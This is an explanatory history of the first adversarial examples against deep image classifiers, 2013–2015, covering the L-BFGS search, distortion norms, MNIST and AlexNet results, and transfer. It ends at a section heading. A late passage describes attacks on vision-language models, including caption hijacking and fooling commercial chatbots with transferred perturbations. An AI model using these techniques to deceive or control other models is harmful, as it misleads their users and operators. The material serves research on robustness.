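# The first adversarial examples in deep image classifiers, 2013 to 2015

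## Image classifiers in 2013 and how changes to an image are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier that got the original right gets the changed version wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make one for every neural network and every image they tried, with changes a person can hardly see. Some of the changed images also misled other networks, including networks trained on different images.

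### From pixels to a loss

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Listing these values row by row gives a vector x with one entry per pixel. A colour image needs three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

The simplest such function is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Lecture slides from Stanford CS231n (2025) give the example of a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for the class "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, which gives a dog score of 437.9. The cat score is −96.8, so the classifier scores "dog" far above "cat". A deep network stacks many layers of this kind, with a simple non-linear function between layers, and the last layer produces the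 scores.

Scores can be any size, so most classifiers of the period turned them into probabilities with a function called softmax. For a class c with score S_c,

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a change to the image can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

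The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image and label. With softmax, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. In the example with three scores, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a large set of labelled images. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how much the loss would change for a small increase in each weight. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the gradient, works backwards through the network from the output, one layer at a time.

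Adversarial examples rely on the fact that the loss also depends on the image. Anyone with access to a trained network can hold its weights fixed and extend backpropagation to the pixels to obtain the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list with one number per pixel value. In the four-pixel classifier, a weight's effect on the dog score depends on the value of the pixel it multiplies, so the second weight has the most influence because the second pixel is the brightest. A pixel's effect depends on its weight. One more unit of brightness in the third pixel adds 2.1 to the dog score, and changing the fourth pixel has no effect.

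A deep network's input gradient differs from one image to the next, and it describes the network's behaviour only close to the image at which it is computed. Within that small region, the network behaves approximately like a linear classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used this approximation in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which appeared in the same month as the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and read it as a map of the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to show where the object was, and they could produce the map with a single backward pass. Szegedy and colleagues instead used L-BFGS, a standard optimization method, to search for a very small change to the image that would alter the network's classification.

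### The data and the networks

The smallest of the three datasets in the 2013 paper was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had long used to test learning methods. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels, or a vector of 784 numbers. Pixel values run from 0 for the white background to 255 for black. Szegedy and colleagues rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1.

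Training error is the share of training images that a classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among images not used in training. A gap between the two is a sign of overfitting, where the model has fitted peculiarities of its training images as well as the general pattern. One common remedy is weight decay, which adds to the loss a penalty for large weights. In the 2013 paper, the penalty for each layer was λ Σ w_i² / k, where the w_i are the weights, k is the number of units in the layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

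The main MNIST experiments used six models. The numbers in a name such as FC100-100-10 give the number of units in each layer. This model has two hidden layers of 100 units each and an output layer of 10, one for each digit.

| Model | Description | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC10(10⁻⁴) | linear classifier with softmax, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| FC10(10⁻²) | the same, λ = 10⁻² | 10% | 9.4% |
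| FC10(1) | the same, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% |
| FC100-100-10 | two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% |
| FC200-200-10 | two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% |
| AE400-10 | softmax classifier on top of a 400-unit autoencoder | 0.57% | 1.9% |

The last model used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The autoencoder's features stayed fixed while the classifier on top learned to recognize the digits. Szegedy and colleagues gave the third model extreme weight decay to test whether adversarial examples would still exist when this penalty was strong enough to substantially reduce accuracy.

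These networks were modest even then. None of the six is convolutional, and the lowest test error in the table is about seven times the 0.23% that LeCun and colleagues list for a committee of 35 convolutional networks. MNIST suited careful measurement because the models were quick to train and easy to vary. Evidence that adversarial examples also affected the strongest systems of the day had to come from elsewhere.

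ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account, explains that entries could name five classes per image because each photograph had only one label but might show several things. An answer counted as correct if the label was among the five. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

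On ImageNet, Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Its entry in the 2012 contest had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. According to a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, most vision researchers had believed that a vision system needed careful hand design and that a neural network would never learn the task from labelled examples alone. By 2014, nearly all the entries were deep networks, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

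The 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network of this design had an error of 18.2%, which is the more relevant figure for attacks on AlexNet. AlexNet has eight layers with weights and 60 million parameters. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning each applies the same small set of filters at every position in the image. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and the output is a softmax over the 1,000 classes. To limit overfitting, Krizhevsky and colleagues used weight decay and dropout, which sets the output of each hidden unit to zero with probability one half for each training image, so that the network cannot depend on particular combinations of units.

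The third system, unlike the others, learned without labels. Szegedy and colleagues call it "QuocNet", after Quoc Le. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer autoencoder on these 200 × 200 colour images. The network had a billion parameters, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. One of its units responded to faces and, by itself, separated them from other images with 81.7% accuracy, on a test set where always answering "no face" would score 64.8%. Other units responded to cat faces and human bodies.

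QuocNet had no classes of its own, so Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier on its last layer to say whether an image showed a car. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so nearly all of the system's weights had never been adjusted to fit a label. Finding adversarial examples in this system, as well as in AlexNet and the small MNIST networks, made them harder to attribute to end-to-end training on labels.

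### The smoothness assumption

The usual evidence that these networks worked was their test error. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the ImageNet contest as having effectively become a measure of progress, with reported error falling from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Relying on test error usually means assuming that training and test data come independently from the same distribution, as the chapter *Generalization* in *Dive into Deep Learning* explains. The MNIST test digits meet this condition quite well, since their writers are different from those of the training digits but come from the same two groups, Census Bureau employees and high-school students. A low error on the test digits is therefore good evidence of how a network will perform on similar digits, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on a digit computed to fool it.

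Researchers still had a reason to expect networks to classify slightly altered images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues found this expectation implicit in earlier arguments for deep networks, which were mostly about images far from any training example. Two views of the same object can have very different pixel values, and one supposed advantage of many non-linear layers was that they let a network give both views the same label. AlexNet seemed to support this. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared activity in its last hidden layer to find the training images most similar to a given test image. The dogs and elephants they retrieved appeared in a variety of poses, and the matches were generally not close to the test image pixel by pixel.

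A network that can generalize to images far from its training examples should also generalize to images very close to them. Let x be a training image and let r be a perturbation, the difference between a changed image and the original. (Some later papers use η instead of r.) As the 2013 paper describes it, the smoothness assumption is that, for a small enough radius ε > 0, the model will assign a high probability to the correct class for any changed image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. The justification is that a change too small to see does not normally turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Szegedy and colleagues add that the same assumption underlies many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that compare a new input with the training examples.

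Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet. The output of a network like AlexNet varies continuously with its input, so if the network is confident and correct about x, it stays that way within some radius of x, though that radius might be extremely small. People believed the radius would be at least as large as the changes that a human viewer fails to notice, and the 2013 experiments contradicted this stronger belief. Testing it requires a way to measure the size of the change r.

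### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The 2013 search tried to keep the L2 norm small. This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to as many as the image has pixel values:

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_n²).

The L2 norm has the drawback that it grows with the size of the image. Change every pixel by the same small amount, and a large image will have moved further than a small one, though the two changes look equally faint. For reporting results, Szegedy and colleagues therefore divided by the number of pixel values n before taking the root. The result is the root-mean-square change per pixel, called distortion from here on:

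distortion = √((r₁² + r₂² + … + r_n²) / n) = ‖r‖₂ / √n.

For MNIST, n is 784 and its square root is 28, so a distortion of 0.06 is an L2 distance of 0.06 × 28 = 1.68. The same distance over AlexNet's 150,528 inputs would be a distortion of only about 0.004, so L2 distances from different datasets cannot be compared directly. Distortion also makes it easy to compare a computed perturbation with random noise, because noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.06 has a distortion of about 0.06.

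A third measure, the maximum norm, became important a year later, with a faster way of making adversarial examples. It is the largest change to any single pixel:

‖r‖_∞ = max |r_i|.

The maximum norm is never smaller than the distortion, and it can be far larger. If every pixel of an MNIST digit moves up or down by 0.06, about 15 of the 255 grey levels, the distortion and the maximum norm are both 0.06, and the L2 distance is about 1.68. If instead two pixels go from white to black, a third goes nine tenths of the way, and the other 781 don't change, the L2 distance is still about 1.68 and the distortion still 0.06, but the maximum norm is 1 and the picture has three dark specks.

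None of these numbers measures how visible a change is. Maji (2026) warns students that distances between whole images can be very unintuitive, and illustrates this with three images that all lie at the same L2 distance from a fourth. A small norm does limit how much an image can change, as the smoothness assumption requires, but whether a person would notice a perturbation also depends on its position and pattern.

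## How the first adversarial images were found

### An experiment that looked like a bug

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, found adversarial examples in 2011 but did not publish them for almost two years, according to an interview he gave on the website of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he says he was too lazy to publish it. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Several people who had meant to contribute dropped out, and most of what remained was about adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper on 21 December 2013 and presented it in April 2014 at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Banff, Canada.

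Drago Anguelov, who led Szegedy's team, describes the experiment in the *Drago Anguelov* episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. The team wanted to build an object detector by taking a network that recognized cats, sending a signal backwards through it to the image, and seeing which parts of the image had led to the classification "cat". Those parts should show where the cat was. (The pixel maps of Simonyan and colleagues rest on much the same idea.) When Szegedy tried it, the network's classification changed to something like "giraffe", but the image looked the same as before. He spent perhaps two months looking for the fault, and during that time he got the same result on MNIST.

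Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, gives a different motive. According to *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on a lecture by Goodfellow, Szegedy wanted to understand how a network worked and used its gradients to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. Goodfellow's lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), include one headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". In this version too, the picture hardly changed and the result looked like a bug. The dates also conflict, because Anguelov puts the discovery in "2013 or so", too late for the result to have been set aside for nearly two years. Both men were speaking from memory, years later.

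### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

The published method asks a more precise question than the early experiments did. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x with m pixel values, and let l be some other label, the target. The task is to

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]^m.

The second condition is the box constraint, which keeps every changed pixel between 0 and 1. Some solution nearly always exists. For example, if x is a handwritten 3 and l is "7", replacing the whole image with a 7 that the network recognizes satisfies both conditions. Nobody knew how much smaller a successful change could be.

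The condition f(x + r) = l makes the problem difficult because a label doesn't change gradually. For almost every image, a tiny change in the pixels leaves the label unchanged, so an optimizer can't use the label to tell which way to go. One can instead require the target's score to be at least as high as every other score. Scores do change gradually, but in a deep network the images that meet this requirement form a region with a complicated shape. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact methods exist for some kinds of network, but they require far too much computation to run on large ones.

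Szegedy and his co-authors therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimize c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]^m.

Here |r| is the size of the perturbation, and the loss is the one used in training, computed as if l were the correct label. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) explains that this choice is appealing because the loss is never negative and, as in training, measures how far the network is from predicting l.

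The constant c > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes changes to the image. If c is large, the best perturbation r may be zero or too small to change the label. If c is small, the optimizer keeps changing the image well after the label has switched, making the network more confident in the target label l. As *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, a penalty method does not guarantee a solution that meets the original condition. One has to check the label after each attempt and adjust c.

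### A case that can be solved by hand

A linear classifier with two classes shows how this works. It computes a score w·x + b and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose that x has a positive score and the target is B. The perturbation has to lower the score by w·x + b, and each unit of distance lowers it most if r points directly against w. Any sideways movement adds length without affecting the score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shortest perturbation, leaving aside the box constraint, as

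r = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²,

which has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. It takes the image exactly to the boundary between the classes, and in practice one goes slightly further.

If an MNIST-sized image has 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the score is 3, then ‖w‖ = 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, the L2 distance is 3/2.8 ≈ 1.07, and the distortion is 1.07/28 ≈ 0.038. Changing every pixel by this amount, about 10 of the 255 grey levels, in the direction that lowers the score reduces it to zero.

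The box constraint can make the perturbation larger. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are background, with a value of exactly 0, and can't go lower. If half of the pixels in the example couldn't change in the required direction, the other half would each have to change twice as much. The L2 distance would rise to about 1.52 and the distortion to about 0.054.

The penalty form can also be solved by hand here, again without the box. With cross-entropy as the loss and the L2 norm as |r|, setting the derivative to zero shows that the best r leaves class A with a probability of c/2.8. (Above c ≈ 2.67, the best r is zero.)

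| c | L2 distance | Distortion | Probability of target B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5% | image unchanged |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.027 | 29% | still A |
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.038 | 50% | on the boundary |
| 0.28 | 1.86 | 0.066 | 90% | B |
| 0.028 | 2.71 | 0.097 | 99% | B |

So the best choice of c is just under 1.4, where the penalty form gives almost exactly the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary.

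The 2013 paper describes this slightly differently, as a line search for the *minimum* c > 0 whose minimizer gets the label l. In the example, every positive value below 1.4 succeeds, so there is no minimum, and lowering c makes the perturbation larger. With the formula as printed, the search should look for the largest c that still succeeds.

The wording would be right if the constant multiplied the loss instead of |r|. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, set up the problem that way and correctly look for the lowest value that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, multiply the squared distance by c and describe searching for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. But a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), multiplies the norm by c and describes a search that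 tries larger and larger values until one succeeds. In the linear example, that search would either succeed at its first value, with a needlessly large perturbation, or never succeed. The mistake in the 2013 paper is probably only in the description, since a search that drove c towards zero would be unlikely to produce such small perturbations.

### One run of the search

Tabacof and Valle reimplemented the method and published its steps. The method takes an image that the network classifies correctly, a target label and the trained network, whose weights stay fixed. Their constant C multiplies the loss, so it corresponds to 1/c in the 2013 formula.

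For a given C, L-BFGS searches for r. At each iteration, a forward pass through the network gives the loss for the current x + r, and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the pixels. Adding the gradient of the size term gives the gradient of the whole objective. Plain gradient descent would step directly downhill along this gradient. L-BFGS also estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over recent steps, so it can take long steps where the slope is steady and short ones where it changes quickly. A full table of curvatures for an AlexNet input would have about 23 billion entries, so L-BFGS stores only a short record of recent steps, 15 of them in Tabacof and Valle's version. The box-constrained form of the method also keeps each pixel within its bounds. The search ends when the objective stops improving or when it reaches an iteration limit, which is 150 in their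 version.

The program then checks which label the network gives x + r. Tabacof and Valle start with a very small C, at which the perturbation is too small to work, and double it until the network assigns the target label. They then try the midpoint between a value that failed and a value that succeeded, keep the half that still contains the switch from failure to success, and repeat until the gap is negligible. To save time, each new minimization starts from an r that an earlier one found. The output is the r from the last success. Because the search stops close to the point of failure, the final image will often lie just across the boundary, where the target class scores only slightly higher than the other classes.

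The attacker also has to choose the target label. Finding the smallest perturbation that causes any mistake requires running the search for every wrong label and keeping the smallest result. Tabacof and Valle picked targets at random because this would have taken too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### An upper bound, at a price

According to the 2013 paper, the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, or roughly, shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a deep network generally isn't convex, and L-BFGS can settle in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The size of the perturbation it returns is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the network. Carlini and Wagner point out that any attack can only give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof. A failed search is weak evidence of robustness,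 since a better search might have succeeded.

An upper bound on the smallest perturbation is enough to show that tiny changes can fool a network. A loose bound matters more when comparing networks, since a network can look robust merely because the search did badly on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors found smaller perturbations with a method called DeepFool. It treats the network as linear around the current image, applies the formula from the hand-worked case, and repeats from the new image until the label changes, usually within three iterations. On four small networks, the 2013 method's perturbations were on average between 4% and 30% larger than DeepFool's. Some of this gap may come from the choice of target, since DeepFool can target whichever class is nearest. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either.

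In the same experiments, the 2013 method was much slower than DeepFool. On a laptop, it took more than 2 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. DeepFool took 0.05 and 1.1 seconds. Much of the 2013 method's time goes to solving the problem again for each value of the constant, since the best value isn't known in advance. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that the best value differs between ordinary networks and those trained to resist attack, and that penalty methods tend to converge slowly anyway.

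At a few seconds per image, L-BFGS was fast enough to make a few dozen adversarial examples but slow for training on them. At 2 seconds each, making one for every MNIST training image would take about 33 hours, and training would need new ones as the network changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls L-BFGS reliable at finding adversarial examples but attributes the lack of extensive training experiments to the computation it required. The paper's one-step fast gradient sign method made those experiments practical.

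The search also needs the network's gradients, so someone who can only submit images and read the answers can't run it on that network directly. The attack on classifiers that Biggio and colleagues had published earlier in 2013 also needed gradients.

Finding the smallest perturbation is still unsolved in practice. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found. No attack always matched this minimum. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks under the L2 norm scored about 93 out of 100, where 100 means matching the minimum on every image.

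### The comparison with hard-negative mining

Szegedy and colleagues compare their search to hard-negative mining, a technique for training object detectors. After a first round of training, researchers find the examples that the model gets badly wrong, give them more weight in the training set, and train the model again. Szegedy and colleagues describe these hard cases as training images, or parts of them, to which the model gives a low probability when it should give a high one. Before turning to deep networks, Anguelov's team had worked on deformable-parts detectors, which were usually trained this way.

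The adversarial search creates hard examples instead of looking for them in an existing collection. Researchers were already adding randomly shifted or distorted copies of images to their training data, but they drew these alterations from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the network had learned. The adversarial search uses the network's own gradients to find images that the network currently gets wrong. Goodfellow and his co-authors later described training on such images as hard example mining among noisy versions of an image.

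The comparison is weaker for labels. Mined examples are real pictures that someone has labelled, whereas a computed image keeps the label of the original, on the assumption that the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

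## How small the changes were, and the comparison with random noise

### AlexNet and the car detector

Szegedy and colleagues measured an average distortion of 0.006508 across 64 images altered to fool AlexNet. AlexNet labelled every altered image they displayed "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They picked the displayed examples at random and removed none afterwards.

How small 0.006508 is depends on the scale of the pixel values. The paper gives the range 0 to 1 for the search method and for MNIST but doesn't repeat it for AlexNet. If the same range applies to AlexNet, the average change is about 1.7 of the 255 grey levels. The published pictures of the perturbations suggest that it does, because they magnify the differences ten times and show a clear pattern. If the pixels had run from 0 to 255, even the magnified differences would average less than a tenth of a grey level, and the pictures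 would look plain grey.

Szegedy and colleagues took randomly chosen photographs that a car detector built on QuocNet recognized as cars and altered them until it no longer did. The paper does not report how much these images were distorted, so readers can judge the size of the changes only by eye.

### Six models on MNIST

For MNIST, the paper includes a table of the average distortion needed to make each model misclassify every training image. The last two columns give each model's error when Szegedy and colleagues instead added random Gaussian noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

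| Model | Training error | Test error | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error, noise 0.1 | Error, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10(10⁻⁴), linear | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| FC10(10⁻²), linear | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| FC10(1), linear | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| FC100-100-10 | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| FC200-200-10 | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
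| AE400-10 | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The linear classifier with the least weight decay needed a distortion of 0.062, between the figures for the two networks with hidden layers. Those networks made less than a quarter as many test errors but were about as easy to fool. As Goodfellow and colleagues complained a year later, many readers nevertheless took adversarial examples to be a flaw specific to deep networks.

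Weight decay made the model harder to fool but much less accurate. Going from the weakest setting to the strongest multiplied the required distortion by 2.3 and raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Even at the strongest setting, changes averaging 36 grey levels were enough to make the model wrong on every training image. The autoencoder model needed about one and a half times the distortion of the 100-100-10 network, with nearly the same test error.

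The AlexNet perturbations were about nine times smaller per pixel than those for the 100-100-10 network. Their L2 distance was still larger, about 2.5 compared with 1.6, because AlexNet's inputs have many more pixels.

Two later groups repeated the MNIST measurements. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added a convolutional network, which the 2013 MNIST experiments lacked. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, rebuilt five of the six original models and added nine convolutional ones.

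| Model | 2013 paper | Gu and Rigazio | Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | – | 0.123 |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | – | 0.178 |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | – | 0.278 |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.098 | – |
| Convolutional | – | 0.095 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Both groups found adversarial examples for every model, though with larger distortions than in 2013. Part of the gap in Gu and Rigazio's results probably comes from a shortcut. They used one value of the constant c for all the images given to a model, so the easily fooled images changed more than they had to. (Their printed formula for distortion also lacks the square root. Taken literally, 0.084 would be a root-mean-square change of 0.29, so they almost certainly did take the root.)

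Bell and colleagues' results agree with the 2013 table on weight decay, with the same factor of 2.3 between the weakest and strongest settings. They differ on the linear models, which Bell and colleagues found needed clearly more distortion than the networks with hidden layers. The finding that linear classifiers are vulnerable has held up, but they may not be as vulnerable as small deep networks.

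### Random noise of the same size

The noise columns show whether any small change to the pixel values makes these models fail. For the 100-100-10 network, computed perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 caused errors on every training image. Random noise nearly twice as large (0.1) caused none, and noise about five times as large (0.3) caused errors on 5%.

The linear models already misclassified some training images, so their error under noise has to be compared with their training error. Noise of 0.1 left their error close to the training error or slightly below it. Only the model with the strongest weight decay had an adversarial distortion larger than this noise, at 0.14. Even noise of 0.3 raised that model's error only from 21.2% to 22.7%.

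Szegedy and colleagues also showed digits with noise of standard deviation 1, equal to the whole range from white to black. A person can hardly read them, but 51% still received the correct label, compared with about 10% for guessing. The digits altered by the search, shown beside them, have distortions of about 0.06 and are easy to read, but the models they were made for misclassified all of them.

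The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the same conclusion from the 51% figure. The slides give the noise as 0.1, which must be a mistake, since noise of that size caused almost no extra errors in any of the six models. Random changes do little harm because they raise a class's score at some pixels and lower it at others, and most of these effects cancel.

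Random noise is a poor test for this weakness. Someone who tested the 100-100-10 network only with noise would have concluded that it was very stable. The comparison with noise doesn't cover other everyday disturbances, such as blur or a shift of the whole image, which change neighbouring pixels together.

### What "imperceptible" meant

Szegedy and colleagues called the perturbations "imperceptible" in some places in their 2013 paper and "hardly perceptible" in others. They printed examples and put full-resolution versions online for readers to inspect, but did not test whether viewers could see the changes.

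The changes to MNIST images are visible, since a change of 15 grey levels shows up as grey speckle on a plain white background. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that the differences were indistinguishable to the eye only "on some datasets, such as ImageNet". For MNIST they used a weaker standard, that people could still read the digit. They argued that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope even with changes of 0.25 in either direction.

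Better evidence for photographs now comes from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), in which 330 people looked at bird photographs and judged whether each had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: the original and four copies, whose pixel values had changed by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they spotted a majority of the altered images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. Changes of at most one level cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 73.72% to 0.15% on photographs from the same collection.

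The average change for AlexNet, 1.7 levels, is near the low end of that range, so most viewers would probably have missed the 2013 changes too. The comparison is rough because 1.7 is a root-mean-square figure, and some pixels may have changed much more.

Whether people notice that an image was altered depends on more than the size of the largest change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew that some images were altered flagged only 27.4% of those with changes of up to 8 levels, and 42% at 16 levels. In a second test, which compared four attacks at the same limit of 16 levels, viewers picked out 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. Redgrave and Czajka's viewers had the advantage of seeing several versions of the same photograph, which may explain some of the difference at 8 levels.

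Changes that people would dismiss as noise can influence them too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed something else, and one version had a perturbation computed to make networks classify the picture as a cat. The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its size but broke its match with the picture. People chose the first version a few percentage points more often than chance. The effect appeared with changes of 2 to 16 grey levels and grew with their size. It is far weaker than the effect on a network, whose classification changes outright.

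### What happens when the image is saved

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the 2013 search works with fractions. Saving its result rounds every value to the nearest whole number. If the search raises a pixel from 100 to 100.4, saving returns it to 100, but a pixel raised to 100.9 becomes 101. If a perturbation moves every pixel by less than half a unit, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, the saved file is therefore identical to the original and gets the same label.

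The average AlexNet perturbation was too large for rounding to erase. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, and typically by about 0.3, so most of a 1.7-level perturbation would survive. But the search often leaves an image only just across a class boundary, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding sometimes pushes such images back into their true class. Rounding made almost no difference when the distortion was large. Carlini and Wagner also found that rounding slightly weakened their examples. They repaired the examples by changing one pixel at a time in whole levels, which never failed in their experiments.

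In a famous example from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by about one grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from that year, labelled it a gibbon. They moved every input value by 0.007, which they equate with that smallest step after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 the step would be about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's scale must have been nearly twice as wide, and the 0.007 can't be compared directly with AlexNet's 0.0065.

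According to Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was made to 32-bit numbers and was too small to affect the published 8-bit picture. If so, the published picture gives GoogLeNet the same input as the original panda, and the attack works only for someone who can pass numbers directly to the network. That makes the attack less of a practical threat, but it still shows a fault in the classifier. As Goodfellow and his co-authors point out, a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences too small for the image format to record.

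### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary image classifiers are still vulnerable to small changes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes work from 2023 in which changes of a single grey level gave an attacker full control over a model's captions. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested commercial and openly available models with 90 altered photographs of ten public figures, again with a limit of 8 levels. They had no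 access to the tested models' inner workings, so they computed the changes on other, public models. Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick failed to name the person in 84% to 96% of cases. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a dog as a set of tools.

Some models are much harder to fool than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) compares small open models under an attack that tries to make a model mistake one image for another chosen at random. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when larger changes were allowed, but only about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision at every size of change tested. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or this attack may just be poorly suited to it.

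## The same images misled networks trained separately

Some of the images that the 2013 search altered to fool one network also fooled networks trained separately, an effect researchers now call transfer. The search computes each perturbation from the gradients of one particular network. Another network trained for the same task has different weights and gradients, since training starts from random values. Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect the exact form of the smallest perturbation to be an accident of one training run. If it were, the perturbation would have affected other networks much as random noise does.

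Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that adversarial examples also misled a network trained on different images. This is hard to explain by overfitting, because two networks that had each overfitted their own images would have no obvious reason to fail on the same altered digit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued a year later that extreme non-linearity doesn't explain transfer either, especially since separate networks often agree on the wrong class. Transfer also helps an attacker who can't inspect a network and has to compute examples on a substitute. Biggio and colleagues had already done this against detectors of malicious PDF files.

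### Six models tested on each other's examples

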